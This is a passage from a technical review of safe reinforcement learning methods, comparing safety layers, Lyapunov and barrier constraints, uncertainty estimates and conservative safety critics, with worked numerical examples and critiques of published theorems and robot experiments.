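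*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five safe methods in simulated driving at road junctions without traffic lights. The unconstrained agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. The paper reports the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and the percentage in which the car got stuck.

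| Method | Violations, normal traffic | Stuck, normal traffic | Violations, dense left turn | Stuck, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.1 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 3.3 |
| Linear safety layer | 22.5 | 0.2 | 36.1 | 0.6 |
| Recovery RL | 15.0 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 47.3 |
| FAC | 13.6 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 21.6 |
| Lagrangian | 12.4 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 9.4 |
| USL | 11.5 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

In normal traffic, the safety layer's violation rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than the unconstrained agent's, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 10.7 points over three training runs. Li and colleagues blame the linear approximation for the increase, but the difference is too small to show that there was one. A fairer reading is that the layer made no measurable difference to safety. USL roughly halved the violations in both settings without leaving the car stuck.

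Their own method suggests that a linear condition can still be useful if it comes from a good model. It corrects the car's acceleration and steering with a control barrier function, a condition that keeps the car inside a safe set and is linear in the controls for a suitable vehicle model. The correction also accounts for the model's error, as predicted by a network trained beforehand on 200,000 samples of random driving. In normal traffic, their agent had violations in 10.1% of episodes without the correction and 4.5% with it. When the strictness of the condition stayed fixed instead of varying with the agent's uncertainty, violations were about as rare, at 4.6%, but the car got stuck in 86% of episodes.

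Sampling avoids the tangent approximation by evaluating the cost critic directly at each candidate action. During training, *SGPC* (2026) draws random actions near the policy's current choice, scores them with the critic and uses the results to guide the policy towards actions with a lower predicted violation. The critic can still be wrong, and *SGPC* notes that a consistent offset in the critic's estimates shifts the effective threshold, so the method can classify an unsafe action as safe.

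### A shield that takes its tangent at the proposed action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, October 2026) returns to the linear correction but changes the tangent point and the time horizon. Its critic $h$ estimates whether a walking robot will avoid a fall or other failure for the next $H$ steps, with higher values for safer states. The safety layer, which the paper calls a shield, lets $h$ drop in one step by at most half of its margin above a threshold.

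The shield takes the tangent at the action the policy proposes rather than at a baseline action, so its error depends on how far it moves the action. In the worked example, the policy proposes 0.5. The tangent at the baseline leaves that action unchanged, at a cost of 0.55, while the tangent at the proposal reduces it to 0.26, at a cost of 0.16. This is still three times the allowance, because the cost curves upwards and a single step along the tangent does not reduce the action enough.

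The approximation becomes less accurate as the correction grows, so Ju and colleagues add a term to the training objective, the anticipation loss, which penalises the squared distance between the policy's average action and the corrected one. This trains the policy to propose actions that need little correction. USL's first stage has a similar purpose, since in both methods the final correction works best when it is small.

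If $v$ is the gradient of the predicted safety with respect to the action, the condition takes the form $v^{\top}a\ge c$, and the corrected action is

$$a^*=a_0+\frac{\max(0,\;c-v^{\top}a_0)}{\|v\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,v$$

where $a_0$ is the proposal, $\sigma$ measures the disagreement among five separately trained critics, and $\lambda_s=1{,}000$. The extra term in the denominator prevents the huge corrections that a nearly flat critic would otherwise cause. It does so by relaxing the condition, and it relaxes it more when the critics disagree. This is a questionable choice for a safety device, since unfamiliar situations are where the critics disagree most. With $\lambda_s$ so large, though, the effect is slight unless the gradient is very small: for $\sigma=0.3$, it becomes important only when $\|v\|$ is around 0.01 or less.

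### Corrections in the wrong direction

There are two ways to obtain $v$. The first passes each action through a differentiable physics simulator, applies $h$ to the predicted next state and differentiates the result. This gives accurate gradients as long as the simulator matches the robot. Ju and colleagues warn that if the real robot is heavier or the ground rougher, the shield may correct actions in an inconsistent direction. To first order, a small correction along the model's gradient $v$ changes the true safety in proportion to $v_{\text{true}}^{\top}v$. An error in the length of $v$ makes the correction too weak or too strong, but if $v$ is more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, the correction makes the robot less safe. Curvature alone can't make a sufficiently small correction reduce safety, because the tangent has the right direction at the proposed action.

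The second way is to train a critic that takes both the state and the action as input, as $Q_L$ does, and differentiate it directly. The critic learns from what happened after each action, so this method needs no simulator when the robot acts.

In one recorded run, model mismatch led the shield to make unnecessary corrections. The robot was walking on uneven ground under stronger pushes than in training. For about 15 steps, the simulator-based estimate dropped to around 0.5 while the value at the state the robot actually reached was still close to 1. Ju and colleagues note that an error of the opposite sign would hide an approaching fall.

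The state-action critic was more robust to pushes and rough ground, but the simulator-based version did better when the robot's actions had frequent random errors. The researchers attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action as a direct input, which makes it more sensitive to large disturbances of the action.

Ju and colleagues used the state-action version for their main tests, on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They compared it with baselines that included PPO with randomised training conditions and the same PPO agent with a shield based on a neural control barrier function. On flat and uneven ground, the new method had the highest success rates overall under both random action errors and pushes, while PPO without a shield failed quickly as the errors became more frequent. The paper gives the success rates only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard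 to state exactly.

They also varied the horizon while keeping the linear correction. One step was too short under strong disturbances, while 50 steps made the robot overcautious and sometimes less successful. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second, although their list of settings gives a horizon of 5. This test isolates the effect of a short horizon and shows that a linear correction works better with a moderately long one. They ran no matching test with a curved correction, so we can't tell from the results how many falls the tangent itself still causes.

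## Barrier penalties and uncertainty estimates added to Lyapunov constraints

The projections of Chow and colleagues change an action only if it would violate the Lyapunov condition, and then move it exactly to the boundary, which leaves no margin for errors in the cost critic. Later researchers tried to add a margin, estimate the agent's uncertainty about danger, or avoid the auxiliary cost altogether.

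### A penalty that steepens near the limit

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (LBPO), replaced the projection with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that tends to infinity as the policy approaches the constraint. Let $x(s)$ be the rise in estimated constraint cost when the new policy's action replaces the baseline's:

$$x(s)=Q_D(s,\pi_\theta(s))-Q_D(s,\pi_B(s))$$

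The Lyapunov condition requires $x(s)\le\epsilon$, with the same constant auxiliary cost $\epsilon$ as in action projection. LBPO puts this condition into the objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_B}\big[-Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))-\beta\log(\epsilon-x(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_B)\le\mu$$

Here $Q$ estimates future reward, and $\beta$ sets how conservative the agent is. If $\gamma=0.99$, the slack is 5 and $\beta=0.005$, the value Sikchi and colleagues used most often, then $\epsilon=0.05$ and the penalty changes as follows.

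| Rise in cost, $x$ | Room left, $\epsilon-x$ | Penalty added since $x=0$ | Slope, $\beta/(\epsilon-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0035 | 0.2 |
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0115 | 1 |
| 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 0.0230 | 10 |

The penalty grows slowly, but its slope increases tenfold each time the distance to the constraint limit shrinks by a factor of ten. Gradient descent responds to the slope, so an optimiser that moved in tiny steps would be pushed back harder as it approached the limit.

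LBPO doesn't move in such steps. It replaces the objective with its tangent at the baseline policy, where $x=0$, and takes one step from there. Only the first row of the table therefore affects the update, and the barrier reduces to an ordinary penalty on constraint cost with the weight

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta}{\epsilon}=\frac{\beta}{(1-\gamma)(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(s_0))}$$

The weight is 0.1 when the slack is 5, 1 when the slack is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.05. It stays constant during an update and rises from one update to the next as the policy's cost nears the budget.

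LBPO resembles the Lagrangian method, except that its weight depends only on the current slack and rises before any violation occurs. This removes the delay that makes the Lagrangian method oscillate at the limit.

The formula also shows how $\beta$ affects the slack. The policy stops moving towards the limit when the reward it gains per unit of extra constraint cost equals $\lambda$. If the task offers 0.1 units of reward for each unit of cost, the policy settles with a slack of 5, and doubling $\beta$ doubles the slack to 10. But with the original $\beta$, multiplying all rewards by ten cuts the slack from 5 to 0.5, so a value of $\beta$ that is safe for one task may leave almost no margin in another. Sikchi and colleagues searched four values between 0.005 and 0.02 and used 0.005 for nine of their twelve tasks.

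### Stepping over the barrier

A single update can jump past the barrier. The tangent objective is linear, so its best solution always lies at the edge of the trust region, and the barrier can change only the direction of the step, not its length.

In the earlier example, the robot's constraint cost rises by $0.1a+2a^2$ when it drives faster by $a$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the barrier's initial push against acceleration is only $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, so a modest reward for speed outweighs it. If the trust region allows a step to $a=0.5$, the cost rises by 0.55, and the barrier is undefined because it takes the logarithm of $0.05-0.55=-0.5$.

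The algorithm also uses a line search that shortens the step until it satisfies both the trust region and the Lyapunov condition. In this example, halving the step twice gives $a=0.125$, where the rise is 0.044 and the step passes. The line search evaluates the critic at the new action instead of relying on a tangent, so it can catch the linearisation error that action projection misses. It also helps when the baseline action is already the safest one, because the slope of the cost is then zero and so is the barrier's gradient. However, Sikchi and colleagues don't specify whether the search checks the condition at each sampled state or only on average. Checking only the average would allow rare but dangerous changes, as parameter projection does.

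The barrier also has no meaning once the policy is over budget. The slack is then negative, and so is $\beta/\epsilon$, so the unchanged formula would reward constraint cost. CPO and Chow and colleagues' method both switch to reducing cost in this situation, but the published pseudo-code for LBPO has no such step. The appendix also includes an instruction to ignore the barrier when $\beta$ is below 0.05. Every value of $\beta$ in the experiments is below that, so the threshold presumably applies to some other quantity.

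### The barrier still depends on the critic

Both the penalty and the line search use the learned critic $Q_D$. If the critic predicts a rise of 0.04 and the true rise is 0.08, the step passes a check with a limit of 0.05 even though the true rise exceeds it. The barrier only keeps the policy further from the budget, so moderate errors are less likely to make it exceed the budget.

LBPO improves on the 2018 deep algorithms in one respect, by measuring the baseline's cost from new episodes instead of taking it from the critic. In the two-route example, a critic that halved the hazard's cost let the agent's actual cost drift to twice its budget. With a measured slack of 0.2, the same critic would let the agent take the hazardous route 30% of the time, which would bring its cost exactly to the budget. The next measurement would show no slack, and the drift would stop.

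The measured cost also has sampling error. LBPO averages over 30 episodes per update, so if the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average has a standard error of about 5.5, which is more than the slack in the example above.

Sikchi and colleagues tested sensitivity to critic error on a small problem. An agent moves on a plane for ten steps, and its reward and constraint cost at each step both equal its distance from the starting point, with total cost limited to 2. They trained the critic on progressively fewer samples, using five random seeds. Violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection, while LBPO was more robust. However, the problem favors LBPO because reward and cost rise together, so the best permitted policy is exactly at the limit, and any method without a margin will often exceed it.

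### Twelve tasks in Safety Gym

The main experiments used Safety Gym's goal-reaching and box-pushing tasks at two difficulty levels. The robots were a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car and the four-legged Doggo. Each experiment used three random seeds, with 20 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The baselines included CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, and a reimplementation of Chow and colleagues' action projection, whose original code was unavailable.

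All the constrained methods started from the same safe policy, trained on constraint cost alone. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that this preliminary training can itself violate the constraint, and they suggest using a simple hand-designed controller instead on real robots.

The table averages the published results over the eight tasks with the point and car robots. The second column gives the share of policies produced during training that were over budget, and the third gives the final return relative to unconstrained PPO.

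| Method | Unsafe policies | Return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 0.47 |
| CPO | 55% | 0.21 |
| Action projection | 49% | 0.30 |
| BACKTRACK | 67% | 0.45 |
| LBPO | 6% | 0.38 |

LBPO's worst task was the harder goal task for the point robot, where 34% of its policies were unsafe. Training on constraint cost alone had failed to find a safe policy there, so LBPO lacked the safe baseline it requires. The Doggo results add little evidence about safety, because no constrained method reached a tenth of PPO's return and a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to collide with anything.

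Sikchi and colleagues designed BACKTRACK as an experimental control that maximises reward while the policy is within its cost budget and minimises cost when it isn't, with no other protection. They argue that this recovery rule is enough to explain how CPO and action projection perform. The averages only partly support this. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies and earned more reward than either method, so the constrained updates of CPO and action projection did prevent some violations but also lowered reward.

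The comparison between BACKTRACK and LBPO is more informative. They used the same trust region, so small steps alone can't account for LBPO's low violation rate. The experiments don't separate the barrier's effect from the line search's, although larger values of $\beta$ did make the agent more cautious. The paper also doesn't explain how it converts between the discounted cost in LBPO's formula and the budget of 25, which applies to an undiscounted total over 1,000 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, 25 units of cost spread evenly over an episode have a discounted total of only 2.5.

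### Uncertainty in the choice of action

The barrier leaves the same margin in states that were common in the critic's training data and in states that never appeared there. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, by Jeddi and colleagues, adds an uncertainty estimate that can vary from state to state. The estimate affects a separate step that chooses which action the agent carries out, not the Lyapunov constraint. The slack, the Lyapunov function and the test on action probabilities are the same as in safe DQN.

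For that step, a group of neural networks predicts the probability $P$ that a sequence of actions will violate the constraint within a given number of steps. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data, and dropout randomly switches off some of its units at each prediction. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, so the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. The agent picks the actions that minimise

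$$\lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}[P]+\lambda_v\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[P]}$$

Suppose one action has a mean predicted risk of 0.10 with a spread of 0.02, and another has a mean of 0.08 with a spread of 0.10. With both weights equal to 1, the scores are 0.12 and 0.18, and the agent chooses the first action because its risk is better known.

However, Jeddi and colleagues give $\lambda_v$ as −2000, which they call relatively small. A negative weight reverses the preference, so the agent seeks out actions whose risk it can't predict. The value may be a misprint, or it may be deliberate, since they want the agent to explore and argue that the Lyapunov part already guarantees its safety. But the agent chooses from all actions, including those that fail the Lyapunov test, so that guarantee doesn't cover what it does during training.

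The method only partly addresses critic error. The estimated slack and the Lyapunov test still use a single cost critic without accounting for its uncertainty. Networks trained on similar data can also give the same wrong answer.

Jeddi and colleagues tested the method only in grid worlds. The rate of random moves and the cost of a collision matched the 2018 experiments. One set of tasks had fixed obstacles and budgets of 1 and 5. In another, eight obstacles moved at random on a 16×16 grid, the agent saw only a 5×8 window, and the budget was 10. The baselines were safe DQN and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

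With fixed obstacles, the new method had the lowest constraint cost at every obstacle density, and it earned more reward than safe DQN on crowded grids. It was within the constraint budget from the earliest episodes, whereas safe DQN met the budget only near the end of training. The paper presents these results mostly as curves and doesn't report the number of random seeds. The early safety is hard to explain, since an untrained network has no information about which actions are dangerous.

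The experiments can't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed, because the agent also had a Transformer network that gave it a memory of earlier observations. Jeddi and colleagues credit the memory for the higher returns and the action choice for the fewer collisions, but they did not test either alone.

### A set of policies without an auxiliary cost

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, propose a set of policies that the agent could search without first choosing an auxiliary cost. A policy belongs to the set if, at every state,

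$$C(s)+\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,D_{\pi_B}(s')\;\le\;\max\big(d_0,\;D_{\pi_B}(s)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the cost of taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the baseline. It can be at most the full budget or the baseline's remaining cost, whichever is higher.

Their proof that this set contains an optimal policy assumes a deterministic environment, where a deterministic optimal policy follows a single path. It also assumes that this policy passes the Lyapunov test built from the ideal auxiliary cost. The Lyapunov function then can't exceed $d_0$ anywhere on the path, and since it is at least as large as the baseline's remaining cost, the left-hand side stays within $d_0$ too. At all other states, the proof replaces the optimal policy's actions with the baseline's, so the left-hand side equals $D_{\pi_B}(s)$ and the condition still holds.

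Both assumptions are a problem. The second relies on Chow and colleagues' requirement that the baseline be extremely close to the optimum. The first doesn't guarantee a deterministic optimal policy, although Mhamed and Gu infer that it does. The two-route example is a counterexample if the agent controls which route it takes. The environment is then deterministic, but the best policy takes the hazardous route 30% of the time.

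The proof also shows only that the set contains an optimal policy, and some other policies in the set are unsafe. Suppose a corridor has three shortcuts in a row, each with a constraint cost of 0.3, and the baseline avoids them all. With a budget of 0.3, each shortcut passes the test on its own, because it is tested as if the agent returned to the baseline afterwards. A policy that takes all three has a total constraint cost of 0.9. The auxiliary cost is meant to prevent this by dividing the slack among the states.

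### The algorithm that Mhamed and Gu tested

SCPO, short for Safety Critic Policy Optimization, doesn't search this set. It trains a safety critic to estimate $q(s,a)$, the probability that the episode will stay within the cost limit, and adjusts the reward before an ordinary PPO update:

$$r'=r\,q^k-w\,(1-q^k)\,C(s)$$

The power $k$ controls how much reward a risky action loses, and the fixed weight $w$ sets the penalty on cost in unsafe situations. The state includes the cost so far in the episode, because the same action may be acceptable early on but break the limit later. The limit applies to each episode, whereas the Lyapunov methods limit the average cost.

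In one of the paper's examples, the published values correspond to a risky action with a reward of 200 that stays within the limit half the time, and a safe action with a reward of 20. With $k=1$, the risky action has a value of 100. With $k=4$, its value falls to 12.5, so the agent prefers the safe action. If the risky action were safe 90% of the time, its value at $k=4$ would be 131, and the agent would need $k=22$ to reject it. The experiments used values of $k$ from 2 to 5. SCPO therefore discourages violations without setting a fixed limit on their probability.

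The method avoids the auxiliary cost by dropping the Lyapunov condition, but it is still vulnerable to critic error. If the critic estimated $q$ as 0.95 instead of 0.5 for the first risky action, that action's value at $k=4$ would be 163 instead of 12.5. The output layer starts near zero, so the critic rates every state as unsafe until experience shows otherwise, but nothing in later training keeps its estimates pessimistic.

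Mhamed and Gu trained a simulated ball on four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a free set of test environments, with four random seeds. The ball had to circle, run, reach a goal or gather objects in episodes of 250 steps. The cost limit was 25 for circling and running, 10 for reaching and 0.2 for gathering. The baselines were unconstrained TRPO, two Lagrangian methods, CPO, and a variant of CPO that first maximises reward and then projects the policy's weights back towards the constraint.

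In the paper's curves, SCPO's cost fell below the limit sooner than the baselines' and varied less, while its final return was similar on most tasks and much higher on gathering. The baseline results come from an existing benchmark, and the paper doesn't state whether those agents also observed their cost so far. If they didn't, the extra information may explain part of SCPO's advantage.

### Later barrier and uncertainty methods

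Barrier penalties like LBPO's are still in use, and Kushwaha and Biron list two examples from 2024. One adds a smooth logarithmic barrier to the policy's training loss and was tested in Safety Gym and on the four-legged Unitree A1. The other uses a soft barrier penalty whose strength the designer can control. Kushwaha and Biron caution that such methods often enforce safety only in expectation or through approximate penalties. They add that reward shaping can still allow violations and that its results depend on the chosen weights. SCPO's adjusted reward has both of these weaknesses.

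Kushwaha and Biron describe a method that learns unknown parts of a system's dynamics by Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. The method uses this range to tighten the safety condition itself, so the agent has less freedom where the estimates are less certain. This gives a probabilistic guarantee but requires a model of the dynamics, which the methods of Jeddi and colleagues and of Sikchi and colleagues do not need.

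## Training a safety critic to overestimate danger

All the methods so far depend on a learned estimate of constraint cost, and underestimating that cost does more harm than overestimating it. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why a cost critic needs more care than a reward critic. If a reward critic overrates every action by the same amount, the agent still makes the same choice, because only the ranking matters. But a cost critic's estimate is compared with a fixed budget, so its absolute value matters too. If the budget allows a 5% chance of failure and the critic estimates a policy's 10% chance as 2%, the policy is accepted even though it fails at twice the allowed rate.

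In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore trained the critic to overestimate danger. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), uses this pessimistic estimate both to update the policy and to reject individual actions.

### A yes-or-no report of failure

The safety signal in CSC is a constraint cost of 1 when a catastrophic failure occurs, such as a robot falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so the expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ is the probability of failure. The constraint $J_C(\pi)\le\chi$ limits this probability to at most $\chi$. The designer doesn't have to supply a distance reading, a model of the dynamics, a safe controller or a list of unsafe states.

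The drawback is that the agent must experience failures to learn what leads to them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that zero failures is impossible when all the data come from the agent's own experience, so they aim for a low failure rate.

The safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the probability of failure after action $a$ in state $s$. The paper defines this probability without a discount, but trains the critic with $\gamma=0.99$ on episodes of 500 steps. At the start of an episode, an accurate discounted critic would output less than 0.01 even if failure at the last step were certain. Some of the deliberate overestimate therefore only offsets the discount.

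### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

The idea of training a critic to be pessimistic comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. The policy drifts towards actions whose value the critic has overestimated, and the agent can't correct the mistake by trying them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on the policy's value.

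A safe estimate of danger has to be an upper bound, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the sign of the added term. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer. The target $y$ is the reported cost plus $\gamma$ times the critic's previous estimate for the next state and the policy's next action.

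The squared error term trains the critic in the usual way, pulling each estimate towards what happened after the action. The expectation over the policy's actions has a minus sign, so minimising the loss pushes up the estimated danger of whatever the policy would do now. The expectation over the buffer pushes down the estimates for actions the robot has already taken. The weight $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the experiments, sets the strength of both pushes. The two pushes cancel for any action equally common in the policy and the buffer.

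### An overestimate on average, but not for each action

With a table of states and actions, one can find the minimum by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. For each action,

$$Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[y]+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a|s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal D}(a|s)$ is the action's share of the buffer's data in that state. Suppose a robot at a junction has turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, and its current policy chooses each half the time.

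| Action | Share in the buffer | Share in the policy | Shift in estimated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 50% | −0.19 |
| Right | 20% | 50% | +0.75 |
| Average over the policy | | | +0.28 |

The critic overestimates the danger of the policy as a whole but underestimates the danger of turning left. If the true failure rate of a left turn is 15%, the critic's estimate for it falls below zero. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) similarly describes a cost version of conservative Q-learning that raises estimated costs for actions outside the data and lowers them for actions inside it.

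Without the term for actions in the data, Kumar and colleagues' method gives a bound that holds for every action, but the bound is much looser. They needed only the policy's average value, so they gave up the per-action bound to get a tighter estimate. That is reasonable for judging a policy, but it suits CSC less well because CSC vetoes actions one at a time.

The average overestimate also depends on how far the policy has moved from the data. At each state it equals $\alpha$ times

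$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a|s)}-1$$

This sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that it falls to zero when the policy matches the data. CSC keeps successive policies within a trust region of 0.01, which corresponds to a Pearson divergence of about 0.02. If the buffer held only the previous policy's actions, the overestimate at each state would be about $0.5\times0.02=0.01$. The overestimate accumulates along an episode because the targets carry it back from later states. Older data in the buffer make it larger.

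The bound also applies only to the policy that the critic trained against. The next policy update favours actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates. If the robot at the junction began turning left 90% of the time before the critic was updated, the average shift would be −0.09, and the critic would underestimate the new policy's danger. CSC alternates between critic and policy updates, which limits this error but doesn't rule it out.

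### The policy update and its penalty weight

CSC looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward under much the same two limits as CPO: a surrogate constraint on cost, with $\chi$ as the budget, and a trust region of size $\delta$. It computes the cost advantage $\hat A_C$ from the pessimistic critic. The main difference is in how the two methods solve the problem. CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update, while CSC goes back to a learned penalty weight $\lambda$ and moves the policy in the direction that raises

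$$A_R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\hat A_C(s,a)$$

where $A_R$ is the advantage for reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ the estimated danger has a weight of $100\lambda$. A line search then shortens the step until the policy is inside the trust region, and after 20 failed attempts CSC leaves the policy as it was. The search doesn't check the cost constraint, as CPO's does. If $\lambda$ is too low, a step can exceed the budget, and the penalty rises only afterwards, with the delay that affects the Lagrangian method in general.

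Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that their method, unlike CPO, doesn't replace the constraint with a linear approximation. But they add the cost constraint to the objective as a penalty, and each policy step follows the gradient of that objective at the current weights, so the step still uses a linear approximation.

### Theorem 1 with real numbers

Theorem 1 bounds the next policy's probability of failure. With high probability,

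$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+B$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error in measuring the current failure rate from a limited number of samples, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the expected cost advantage. The last term, $B$, is the extra term in CPO's bound and is proportional to $\epsilon_C$, the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage at any state. The critic's overestimate lowers the bound by $100\Delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

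With the paper's settings, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is again about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one changes the chance of failure by at most one percentage point in every state, then $\epsilon_C=0.01$ and the last term is 14. That is too large to limit a probability, which can't exceed 1.

| Largest expected cost advantage, $\epsilon_C$ | Last term of the bound | Overestimate $\Delta$ needed to cancel it |
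|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 14 |
| 2 (the value in the proof) | 2,800 | 28 |

Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so the proof uses an upper limit of 2. To guarantee a failure probability below $\chi$, the critic must then overestimate the expected advantage by more than 28. The critic used by Bharadhwaj and colleagues can't make an error that large, because its estimates lie between 0 and 1 and so it can't misjudge an advantage by more than 2.

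The bound also stays above $\chi$ in the favourable case in the first row. If the buffer holds only the previous policy's data and the critic overestimates all later states equally, $\Delta$ is about 0.01, which lowers the bound from $\chi+14$ to $\chi+13$.

The paper also gives a formula for an $\alpha$ large enough to secure the guarantee. Even with no sampling error and a policy that changes by the full trust region in every state, the formula requires $\alpha$ above about 1,400, but the experiments used 0.5. In a state where the policy hasn't changed, the formula gives no finite value, because the loss adds no overestimate for $\alpha$ to multiply.

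A smaller problem is that Theorem 1 has $\zeta$ shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of samples. The error of an average normally shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, and the proof of Theorem 3 uses the square root. Theorem 1 gives a good reason to prefer a pessimistic critic, but it doesn't provide a reliable failure rate.

### Theorem 2 and the weight that is supposed to fall

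Theorem 2 concerns reward. After $T$ policy updates with learning rate $\eta$, the gap between the best policy's reward and the current one's is at most

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}+K\,\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda_t}{\eta T},\qquad K\le(1-\chi)+\frac{4\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The terms without $\lambda$ are the ordinary rate for learning without a constraint, and they vanish as $T$ grows. The remaining term is the price of safety. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum of the penalty weights is bounded because $\lambda$ strictly decreases during gradient descent.

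However, gradient descent on $\lambda$ lowers the objective, often by raising $\lambda$. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard method increases $\lambda$ when the policy violates its cost budget. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the measured failure rate is 0.10 and the average estimated advantage is zero. With the paper's learning rate of 0.04, $\lambda$ should rise by $0.04\times0.05=0.002$. The update rule in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign and would lower $\lambda$ after a violation. This is presumably a misprint, since the correct sign follows from the objective given a few lines earlier. But the theorem's claim requires $\lambda$ to fall, which a working algorithm can't guarantee.

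Even if the weight $\lambda$ did always fall, the gap might not close. If $\lambda$ levelled off at 0.01, for example, the sum would grow in proportion to $T$, and dividing by $T$ would leave a constant gap. The gap closes only if the average weight goes to zero, which one would expect only where the constraint doesn't restrict the policy.

The size of $K$ is uncertain too. As stated, it is about 5,600 with the paper's settings. Substituting the overestimate that Theorem 1 requires puts a minus sign in front of the large term, and elsewhere in the appendix Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the reward lost to safety as negative. With the minus sign, the bound on lost reward improves as the critic becomes more pessimistic. The authors recognise that this can't continue in practice, because a critic that grossly overestimates danger would reject every action and the robot would stop. The bound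 also contains the logarithm of the number of actions, which is infinite for the continuous controls in all their experiments.

### Theorem 3 and the total number of failures

If the designer shrinks the limit $\chi_t$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, Theorem 3 bounds the total number of failures in $T$ samples by a multiple of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With a limit of exactly $1/\sqrt t$ in episode $t$, the limits allow about 200 failures in the first 10,000 episodes and 2,000 in the first million. The paper describes this as convergence to a policy that incurs no failures, but failures only become rarer, and the description is true only as the number of episodes goes to infinity.

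The proof assumes that the critic's overestimate cancels the last term of Theorem 1 in every episode. If it doesn't, the differences add up and the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes. $|\mathcal S|$ is also infinite when states are continuous. The experiments kept $\chi$ fixed, so they tested a different procedure from the one in the proof.

### Five simulated robots

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated tasks, with episodes of 500 steps and four random seeds.

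| Task | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| A point agent crosses a maze with traps | It spends 25 steps in traps |
| A car with more complex dynamics does the same | It spends 25 steps in traps |
| A Panda robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| The same arm pushes a block across a table | The block's centre leaves a 15 by 35 cm area |
| A four-legged Laikago robot walks as fast as it can | The robot falls |

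They compared it with CPO, unconstrained TRPO, and TRPO with 10 subtracted from the reward for each failure. The most similar baseline was a method they called Q-ensembles, adapted from the 2017 system Leave No Trace. It also has a safety critic, but measures uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 networks instead of using the conservative loss.

CSC had far fewer failures during training than the baselines, with a reported reduction of up to 50%, and its reward was about as high or higher. CPO and Q-ensembles also ended with almost no failures, but CSC got there much sooner, which matters most for a method meant to be safe while it learns. A stricter limit reduced failures and slowed the growth of reward. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the improvement on each task is hard to quantify. The threshold is also uncertain because the main figure, which covers four of the tasks,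 lists it as 0.03, while the appendix figure with the full results lists it as 0.05.

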